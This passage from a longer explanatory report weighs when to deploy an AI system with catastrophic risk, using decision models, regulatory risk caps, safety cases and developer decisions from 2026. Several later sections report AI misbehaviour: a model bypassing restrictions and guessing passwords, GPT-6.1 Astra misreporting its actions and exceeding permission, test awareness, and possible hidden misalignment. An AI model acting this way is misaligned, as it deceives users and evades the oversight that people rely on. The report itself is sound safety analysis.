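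If 10,000 researchers each lowered the risk by one in a million, together they would lower it by one percentage point. But if everyone reasoned this way, each would refuse to help because their own contribution was too small, and nobody would do the work. Voting presents the same problem, and many people respond by considering what the whole group can achieve. The developer cannot use the excuse that its contribution is too small, because its decision alone accounts for the entire 6%.

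### Counting future people

The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of H to S. If counting future people makes both a million times larger, the ratio stays the same. So counting them doesn't by itself make every risk of extinction unacceptable, even though many more people could live in the future than are alive now.

Counting future people changes the acceptable risk when it changes the ratio of the benefits lost by waiting to the benefits lost in a catastrophe. Suppose waiting would lose ten years of AI's benefits. If those benefits would last for 1,000 years, the delay loses 1% of them, so the break-even risk is about 1%. If they would last for ten million years, both figures fall to one in a million. This assumes that waiting would remove the danger entirely. If it would remove only part of the danger, the acceptable risk is higher.

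People alive now may lose much more from a delay, because some of them will die before it ends. Nick Bostrom's calculation of how AI could affect life expectancy, explained in the next section, counts only these people. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to count possible future people in full. Some think that preventing a happy life from starting is a serious loss, while others think that it harms nobody.

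In Jones's second model, caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. When γ is 2, consumption is unlimited and the death rate doesn't change, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% is a good reason to be careful about what H means, because holding back in the model means that no generation ever gets the longer lives. In most real decisions, a later generation could still get them.

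Extinction also differs from an equal number of deaths spread over time. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to a certainty that 10% of people die, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify accepting less risk.

The case for taking the risk seriously holds even if we value only people who are already alive, as Jones does in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spending cannot remove all of the risk and may not be very effective, but Jones still finds that spending at least 1% of national output each year to reduce it is justified under most of his assumptions. The exceptions are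 mainly cases where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

### Imposing the risk on everyone

It may be wrong for one company to take the risk for everyone, even if going ahead has the higher expected value. Climbers may choose a dangerous route for themselves, but that does not entitle them to force other people to climb it.

People would choose different limits. Someone who will soon die without a new treatment might value holding back at 20, which gives a break-even risk of 80%. A healthy child might value it at 95, which gives a break-even risk of 5%. In Jones's results, the limit also depends on attitude to risk and wealth. At a 6% risk, a person would accept AI that brought 10% growth if their γ were close to 1 but refuse it if their γ were 2. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* quotes his concern that the entrepreneurs who build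 AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries may also be more willing to gamble, since extra income is worth more to them.

Pettigrew gives an example in which everyone agrees about the facts and the stakes. Eight hikers are roped together on a mountain, and their leader has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous section without consulting the others. If she falls, all of them will be badly hurt. She knows that five would take the risk to reach the summit and three would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

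Buchak defends a stricter rule, that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew objects that her rule would apply even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person was so cautious. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. His weaker rule seems better for public decisions, but it still gives the developer a reason to use something like the squared weights, which would rule out deployment when H is 90.

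Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because one person could then block any new technology, and going without a technology can also harm people who never agreed to that. We accept some danger from other people's driving without making an agreement with each driver. But those risks are small, most people who bear them also benefit from driving, and governments can change the rules after an accident. An AI catastrophe would leave nobody able to change the rules or compensate the victims, so it is more important for the public to have a say beforehand, through elected governments or official risk limits like those discussed later.

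Future people cannot take part in any such decision. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* points out that present choices affect both who will exist and how cautious those people will be, so the developer cannot simply try to respect their attitudes to risk.

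## Deciding whether to wait for a better method

The developer could delay deployment for a few years while researchers improve the system's alignment. Waiting would make the launch safer, but it would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a well-aligned system might help prevent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes Damon Binder's minimal model of this choice, which compares the state risk that builds up during the wait with the one-off step risk of the launch.

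### When the risk is low enough to launch

Let h be the background hazard, here the yearly chance that something other than the new system destroys humanity, and let r be the risk of catastrophe at launch. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends the background hazard. If the developer launches after t years, the chance of a good outcome is the chance that humanity lasts until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

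P = e^(−ht) × (1 − r)

Each further year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion of about h. It raises the second factor, because r is falling. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch grows proportionally faster than the background risk accrues:

(yearly fall in r) / (1 − r) > h

If the launch risk falls at a constant rate k, the yearly fall is k × r, and the two sides are equal when

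r = h/(h + k)

The developer should wait until the launch risk falls to the yearly background hazard divided by the yearly rate at which the launch risk is falling. In Binder's case, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, so the developer should launch when the risk reaches about 1%.

For the invented example, suppose that the background hazard is 0.5% a year and that research lowers the launch risk at a rate of 20% a year. The developer should then launch at a risk of 0.005/0.205, or 2.4%. The assessors currently put the risk at 6%, and the time it takes to fall to 2.4% is

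ln(0.06/0.0244)/0.2 = 4.5 years

Launching now gives a 94% chance of a good outcome, and waiting 4.5 years raises it to 95.4%. Since holding back is worth 95.4 out of 100, the break-even risk is 4.6%, and the developer should not accept the 6% risk of launching now. The exact date matters less than the decision to wait. The first two years bring about three quarters of the gain, and the developer would have to wait about eleven years to do worse than by launching today.

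The result is much more sensitive to the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by less than about 8% a year, the developer should launch immediately. Half of the 6% risk comes from the assessors' doubt about their own analysis, and better alignment methods might not reduce that doubt. If only the other half falls at 20% a year, the best wait is about 14 months.

In Binder's model, if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually die out without the new system, so humanity should launch it sooner or later, however dangerous the launch is. This follows only if nothing else can reduce the background hazard. The model also ignores outcomes worse than extinction and everything good or bad that happens before the launch.

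An actor that cares mainly about its own survival will accept more risk, because more things can destroy one government or company than can destroy humanity. Suppose a government thinks it has a 2% chance each year of being wiped out in a war. With the launch risk still falling at 20% a year, it should launch once that risk reaches 9.1%, so it would use the developer's system today. Sharing a safety technique could backfire. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 6%, the government would launch instead of waiting, at more than twice the risk that is best for humanity.

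### Counting the people who die during the wait

Binder's model gives no weight to the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Bostrom's model focuses almost entirely on such deaths. It measures the expected life-years of people alive today, which superintelligence might extend by curing ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient whose disease is otherwise fatal.

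People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching now then raises life expectancy if

(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Like Jones's second model, this calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom therefore adds safety progress. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Maximising expected life-years gives a rule very like Binder's:

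r = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

The background hazard is now ordinary death. Because 2.5% of people die each year, the acceptable risk is much higher. If research cuts the launch risk by 10% each year, the best time to launch is when that risk is about 19%.

The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
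|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable and there is no reason to keep waiting. When progress is slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer. Progress at a rate between these favours a long wait, because each year still reduces the risk by a useful amount but the work takes many years.

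Other assumptions change these numbers, sometimes greatly. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the centuries of extra life count for less, and the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. The waits are shorter if people expect life after the launch to be much better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers people who value their first extra decades more than later ones. If the risk starts at 50%, they should launch once it falls to 21% when safety progress is 10% a year, and once it falls to 4% when progress is 50% a year.

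In the invented example, the acceptable risk under Bostrom's rule is 10.8%, so a developer facing a 6% risk should launch immediately. Under Binder's rule, with the same launch risk and safety progress, the developer should wait 4.5 years. Waiting one year would raise humanity's chance of survival from 94% to 94.6% but lower the average life expectancy of people alive today from 1,316 years to 1,299. The decision therefore depends on whether 0.6 percentage points of survival are worth about 17 years of life for each living person, which further evidence about alignment cannot settle.

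### Objections to counting only existing people's life-years

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that a count of life-years leaves out many things people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A real patient also decides whether to have the operation, whereas in Bostrom's model a planner decides for everyone. Kulveit expects people to quote Bostrom's paper in favour of speeding up AI, even though it says its analysis supports no particular policy on its own.

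Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that concern for children and other younger relatives favours a later launch, while concern for older relatives favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out.

That answer covers only relatives who are already alive. Another critic pointed out that living people also care whether humanity has a future, and that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on such projects, and often leave large debts to later generations. He is probably right that most people care less about future generations than about themselves. But someone can care much less about future people and still think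 extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and that view is enough to change the recommendation in the example.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* offers some evidence that people value extra life highly even in old age. It cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But those patients were refusing to shorten their lives, and a risky launch could also shorten lives.

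Häggström's strongest objection is that nobody should take such a risk without consent, which he thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population, though not from everyone. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. The objection holds even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation is in the patient's interest still needs the patient's consent. Häggström also complains that Bostrom, by saying that he considers only existing people, has given himself a way to disown the paper's conclusions.

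Some critics also wanted the model to compare superintelligence with other ways of extending life. Bostrom agrees that progress in medicine would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence fifty years from now, since most people alive today could expect to live that long.

### The case for a short pause just before deployment

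When a developer waits may matter as much as how long. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until a superintelligent system exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Once the system exists, safety researchers can test it instead of guessing what it will be like, and perhaps use it to speed up their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow down.

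One scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that the launch risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each of these pauses ends when one of the assumed phases ends. The recommendation is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that safety research will speed up once the system exists and slow down soon afterwards, which nobody has been able to test.

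Testing during the pause would let the developer launch early if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. In the same scenario, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because the developer no longer has to delay systems that turn out to be fairly safe. These gains would shrink if the system recognised the tests.

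A badly run pause could also do harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes. And if computing power keeps growing during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards.

### A cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay

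Both waiting rules require the developer to know how fast research will lower the risk. A regulator could instead cap the risk without choosing a launch date. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed limiting the existential risk each leading AI company may create per month, for example to 1%, as judged by outside assessors. Even with a 1% cap, three companies that each reached it every month for a year would together create a risk of about 30%.

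The same proposal estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a cap and to delay development by at most a year.

Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, making AI more capable and researching safety. The monthly hazard is

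hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

where S is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later system.

Nobody knows how much computing power and time it takes to add 0.69. Gan calls this the productivity of safety research and starts with an assumed value. At that value, a company doing only safety research would take 2.9 months to halve the hazard. The cap in the model is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, having the final system in use would create a hazard 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it 5.8 times, which would take about 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 for delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, 30 months of only safety research would be too short, and no rule could keep both the hazard within the cap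 and the delay within 12 months.

Gan then describes a rule that does keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company puts all its computing power into safety for a year. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its total instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Every advance arrives exactly a year late. At 69% productivity, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for development at full speed. At the assumed productivity, the risk under the rule is 2%.

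Under this rule, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is fairly small only because most of the value comes late, when the systems are better and computing power is much greater. A regulator who could be sure that productivity would not fall below the assumed level could choose a rule with 7.5 months of pure safety research. That would reduce the loss to 4.1%, but the risk at the assumed productivity would be 8% instead of 2%.

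The totals are low because, even in this rule's worst case, the hazard reaches the cap only at the end. The cap alone would allow a total risk of 77% if the hazard stayed there for all 30 months. A regulator who wanted to limit the total would do better to set a risk budget for the whole period.

A cap also has the opposite effect from the waiting rules when safety research turns out to achieve little. Binder and Bostrom recommend launching sooner in that case, because waiting brings so little benefit, whereas a cap makes the company wait longer. When Gan simulates a company that slows down just enough to stay under the cap, the delay grows from 12 months at the assumed productivity of safety research to 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. The extra delay does not necessarily make people safer. At half the assumed productivity, the total risk is 6.6 percentage points higher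 under the cap than if the company went at full speed, because the hazard stays at the cap for so many months.

### How far to trust these numbers

The main inputs to Gan's model are judgements, not measurements. Both the 75% risk at full speed and the judgement that a system of capped risks would reduce it to about 40% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats that system as a one-year pause and uses the reduction to calculate the productivity of safety research. Gan notes that other sources give much lower risks: one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for comparable outcomes.

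A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a milder policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without slowing development. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. The policy lowers the risk to 51% if the risk at full speed is 75%, and to 14% if it is 25%. The total hazard falls by almost half in both cases, but the remaining risk depends heavily on the starting risk. The stricter plan's 8% risk would be about 2% if the risk at full speed were 25% and safety research still reduced the hazard by the same proportion.

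Gan's model gives only limited support to Bostrom's late pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, a one-year pause works best right at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final system, the best time to pause is about nine months in. Pausing then lowers the risk to 27%, only slightly below the 30% from pausing at once. In roughly the last two months, a pause does more harm than good on the model's main assumptions, because the system already in use is dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. This does not directly contradict Bostrom, because Gan's period begins with AI that is already very capable, and Bostrom might count much of it as late.

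Other ways of slowing down can also raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's simulations, limiting the computing power for capability research lengthens development from 18 to 30 months. If safety research is useless, the delay adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk because state hazard builds up for longer.

A regulator could also change the permitted speed as evidence comes in. *Technology Speed Limits* (Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a firm that learns by doing and by waiting, and shows that such an adaptive limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how people will learn about a technology's dangers. The result does not carry over directly to uncertainty about whether safety research works, but the developer in the example has a similar reason not to commit to waiting exactly 4.5 years. It could measure how much its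 methods improve in the first year and then recalculate the best wait.

### When a rival is close behind

A rival can make a long wait pointless. Suppose a rival will catch up with the developer in a year and immediately launch a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe. If the developer waits just under a year and launches first, the chance of a good outcome is 94.6%, provided its system can prevent the rival from causing a catastrophe. If it waits any longer, the chance drops to about 70%. The rival therefore shortens the best wait from 4.5 years to just under one, and reduces the benefit of waiting from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6.

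*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety as relatively attractive. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But the paper estimates that any company's current lead is only a few months.

The leader may be able to wait somewhat longer than its lead suggests before a follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, but it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The twelve-month figure is again a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% follows from it.

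In Gan's simulations, a monthly cap on risk in the leading country lowers that country's risk but raises global risk if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the systems are most powerful, and this gives the follower time to catch up at a dangerous stage. Rules that spread the delay more evenly do not have this effect in the simulations.

If both countries agree to pause, neither loses its position, but each may worry that the other will advance in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could succeed faster the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but under 6 months after two years. Each country then has less time to discover cheating and respond, and needs more expensive monitoring to deter it. The agreement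 remains worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worthwhile even at the start.

These durations depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the number of months. Still, the developer's ideal wait is 54 months, longer than any of these agreements would last. To wait that long safely, it would need a larger lead, much cheaper monitoring, or an agreement that also limits the growth of computing power.

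## How developers and regulators judge partly successful methods today

The developer in the invented example has a risk estimate of 6% and can compare it with a limit. Nuclear and aviation regulators do much the same, because they have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. AI developers more often describe the risk in words and set limits on what a model can do.

### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

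The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear power stations in 1986. Under one of them, an average person's risk of dying soon after an accident at a nearby reactor should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans had about a one in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows a yearly risk of about one in two million. The NRC also uses a target that engineers can check more easily, that a reactor should suffer severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. These goals guide the NRC's rules but are not legal limits on each plant.

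Spread evenly over five years, the 6% in the example is about 1.2% a year, or 120 times the core damage target. Core damage is also far less harmful than the catastrophes considered here. The reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979 without any known deaths. But the target applies to each reactor separately, so if 400 reactors only just met it, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years.

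The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies a standard of less than one failure in a billion flight hours to each catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, which is one in a billion hours. AI developers can't derive a limit this way because there is no record of AI catastrophes that people have come to tolerate.

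The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can destroy the aircraft. For software, manufacturers follow a development process that becomes stricter as the possible harm increases. The FAA does not ask them to prove a failure rate for software, because testing cannot demonstrate low enough failure rates. An alignment method is much more like software than like a pump or a valve, so the software process is its closest parallel in aviation safety.

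### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk limit is the highest acceptable probability of a harm. For example, a regulator might forbid any system that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing more than 1,000 people by over one in 100,000. A capability limit is the level of ability at which a system's developer must add safeguards or stop. That level might be the ability to give an amateur substantial help in making a known biological weapon.

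In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk limits are more principled but harder to apply reliably. A risk limit makes explicit how much danger is too much, and a developer can meet it with either a weaker model or better safeguards, but the developer needs a trustworthy estimate of the risk. Carlsmith's defensible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 40%. With a range that wide, a 1% limit means little, because a developer who wanted to pass could choose the favourable inputs.

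Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability limits, and rely mainly on those limits when making decisions. They think regulators should eventually set the risk limits. This seems a sensible compromise for misuse, where a model's abilities largely determine the danger. It works less well for misalignment, because two equally capable models can differ greatly in what they will do.

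OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of the capability approach. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create new ones. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. OpenAI relies on the word "sufficiently" where the NRC uses a number. The 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The abilities most relevant to a misaligned system, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards, were left as areas for further research.

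European rules also start from capabilities. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define tiers for each serious risk, including loss of control, based at least partly on what a model can do. They may also use estimates of risk, and must justify why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The code requires a safety margin but lets the developer choose its size and the acceptable level of risk. California's law on frontier AI quantifies the harm, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage from one incident, but sets no maximum probability. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit both sets of rules, treats both kinds of risk as "systemic".

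On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more ambitious capability limit. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want the whole industry to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a well-aligned system if its abilities far exceeded their understanding. Such a limit has the advantage of not relying on anyone's judgement that alignment has succeeded.

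OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, so these are not much better than a verbal claim. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

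### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore still needs a limit on risk, which someone has to set.

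To build the case, a developer divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The invented developer might claim that wide deployment carries less than a 1% risk of catastrophe. One smaller claim would be that the system rarely fails in situations like those tested, and the 1,000 clean tests would support it. Another would be that real use resembles the tests. The developer also has to explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Writing this out lets a reviewer see that the tests support the first smaller claim but provide little evidence for the second.

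The main claim of a safety case is usually stated as either true or false, so a decision-maker still has to work out how much to believe it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to express that belief as a probability. They apply Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help to cyber attackers, estimating a probability for each of the lowest claims and then working upwards to the main one. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they have several language models play a panel of experts who compare and revise their answers.

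Suppose a case needs five claims to be true, and assessors have 95% confidence in each. The confidence that all five are true is 77% if the claims are independent and 95% if a single fact decides them all. Assessors who don't know how the claims are related can add up the doubts, which can never understate the total:

confidence ≥ 1 − (5 × 0.05) = 75%

This cautious rule does not require assuming independence, but the confidence it guarantees falls quickly as an argument gets longer, reaching zero with 20 such claims.

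Confidence in a safety claim is also different from the chance that the system is safe. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. If they are wrong, the risk could be anything up to 100%, so all they can guarantee is that the overall risk is below

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 6%

To guarantee a figure close to 1%, they would need about 99.9% confidence in the claim, or a good reason to think the risk would be modest even if the claim were false.

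Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence in a safety case, although trying could improve the case. The numbers can help a developer see which doubts matter most and decide when it has done enough work. They are least reliable for the argument's most basic claims, where someone must judge, for instance, how likely it is that a model hid an ability from its testers. Using a panel of language models makes such judgements more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since models tend to make the same mistakes.

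### Safety cases before training

Developers have usually focused their assessments on deployment, but a capable model can do harm during training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations after a model misbehaves. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

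OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends on several layers of protection. Because alignment works only part of the time, the safety case has to show that these layers will not all fail for the same reason, which is much harder than listing them.

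### Why Anthropic's rating went from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in words. In February 2026, it described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

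Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 5 largely by comparing it with earlier models. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated very low, and its tendencies were no more worrying. It scored better than earlier models on most measures of alignment. In internal use, Anthropic caught it trying to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access to a service in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. One early version guessed common passwords after someone accidentally logged it out.

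A rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 100 such attempts in a million responses. Anthropic does not think these attempts indicate significant risk, because the model was trying to complete a user's task, not pursue its own goal. That makes a deliberate takeover less likely, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious harm without attempting one. Opus 5 also showed elevated awareness of being tested, though less than some other recent models. Anthropic thinks this probably did not undermine its conclusions.

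Comparing each model with the last saves work, but it carries forward any mistake in the original rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the "very low" rating of an earlier model on similar grounds, arguing that Anthropic bases some of its reassurance on comparisons or tests that its own findings put in doubt. The paper questions how much confidence the evidence justifies, and does not claim that the model was unsafe.

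In August, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, kept the new rating. The change came between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the newer model's higher risk rating does not show that it is less aligned. The invented assessors made a similar adjustment when they raised their estimate from 3.3% to 6% to allow for flaws in their own analysis.

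Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case, with eight main claims. It argues that a severe, hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take these phrases to mean 2% and 75%, which gives a 0.5% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to prevent a catastrophe. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5%. If the break-even risk were 1%, the first reader would go ahead and the second would hold back.

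Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" judgment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training that these models received, and the results of the alignment tests. According to the report, each one alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1:1 and each line of evidence divides them by three. If the four lines are independent, the odds fall to 1:81, or about 1%. If a model's ability to hide its aims would make all four look equally good, they count as one line, and the chance is 25%. Anthropic lists greater than expected awareness of testing and stronger than expected covert abilities among the report's limitations, and either could weaken several lines at once.

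### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for more complex tasks with less human help. A model that works with less supervision has more chances to exceed its authority before anyone notices.

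According to the *Wall Street Journal* account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She also described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up at an obstacle, but the persistence that makes a model useful can also lead it to exceed the limits of its task.

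Jain's statement gives neither the model's score nor the score it needed, but the decision shows that a developer can reject a model that mostly works. It also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the next version did worse. An assessor who expected GPT-6 Astra's successor to do as well would have been wrong.

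OpenAI probably lost little by holding back, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train future models from the same base model. In the break-even formula, H was close to S, so even a small risk could justify holding back. We can infer little from this decision about what OpenAI would do if it had much more to lose by waiting. The model also displayed the problem openly in tests.

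In late November, Anthropic decided to wait at an earlier stage. It postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei called this a precaution, not a response to an incident, and said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. At the invented developer's rate of safety progress, six weeks would reduce a 6% risk only to about 5.9%. A delay this short is worthwhile mainly if the company already knows what it needs to fix.

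### Who checks these judgements

| Judgement | Number used | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
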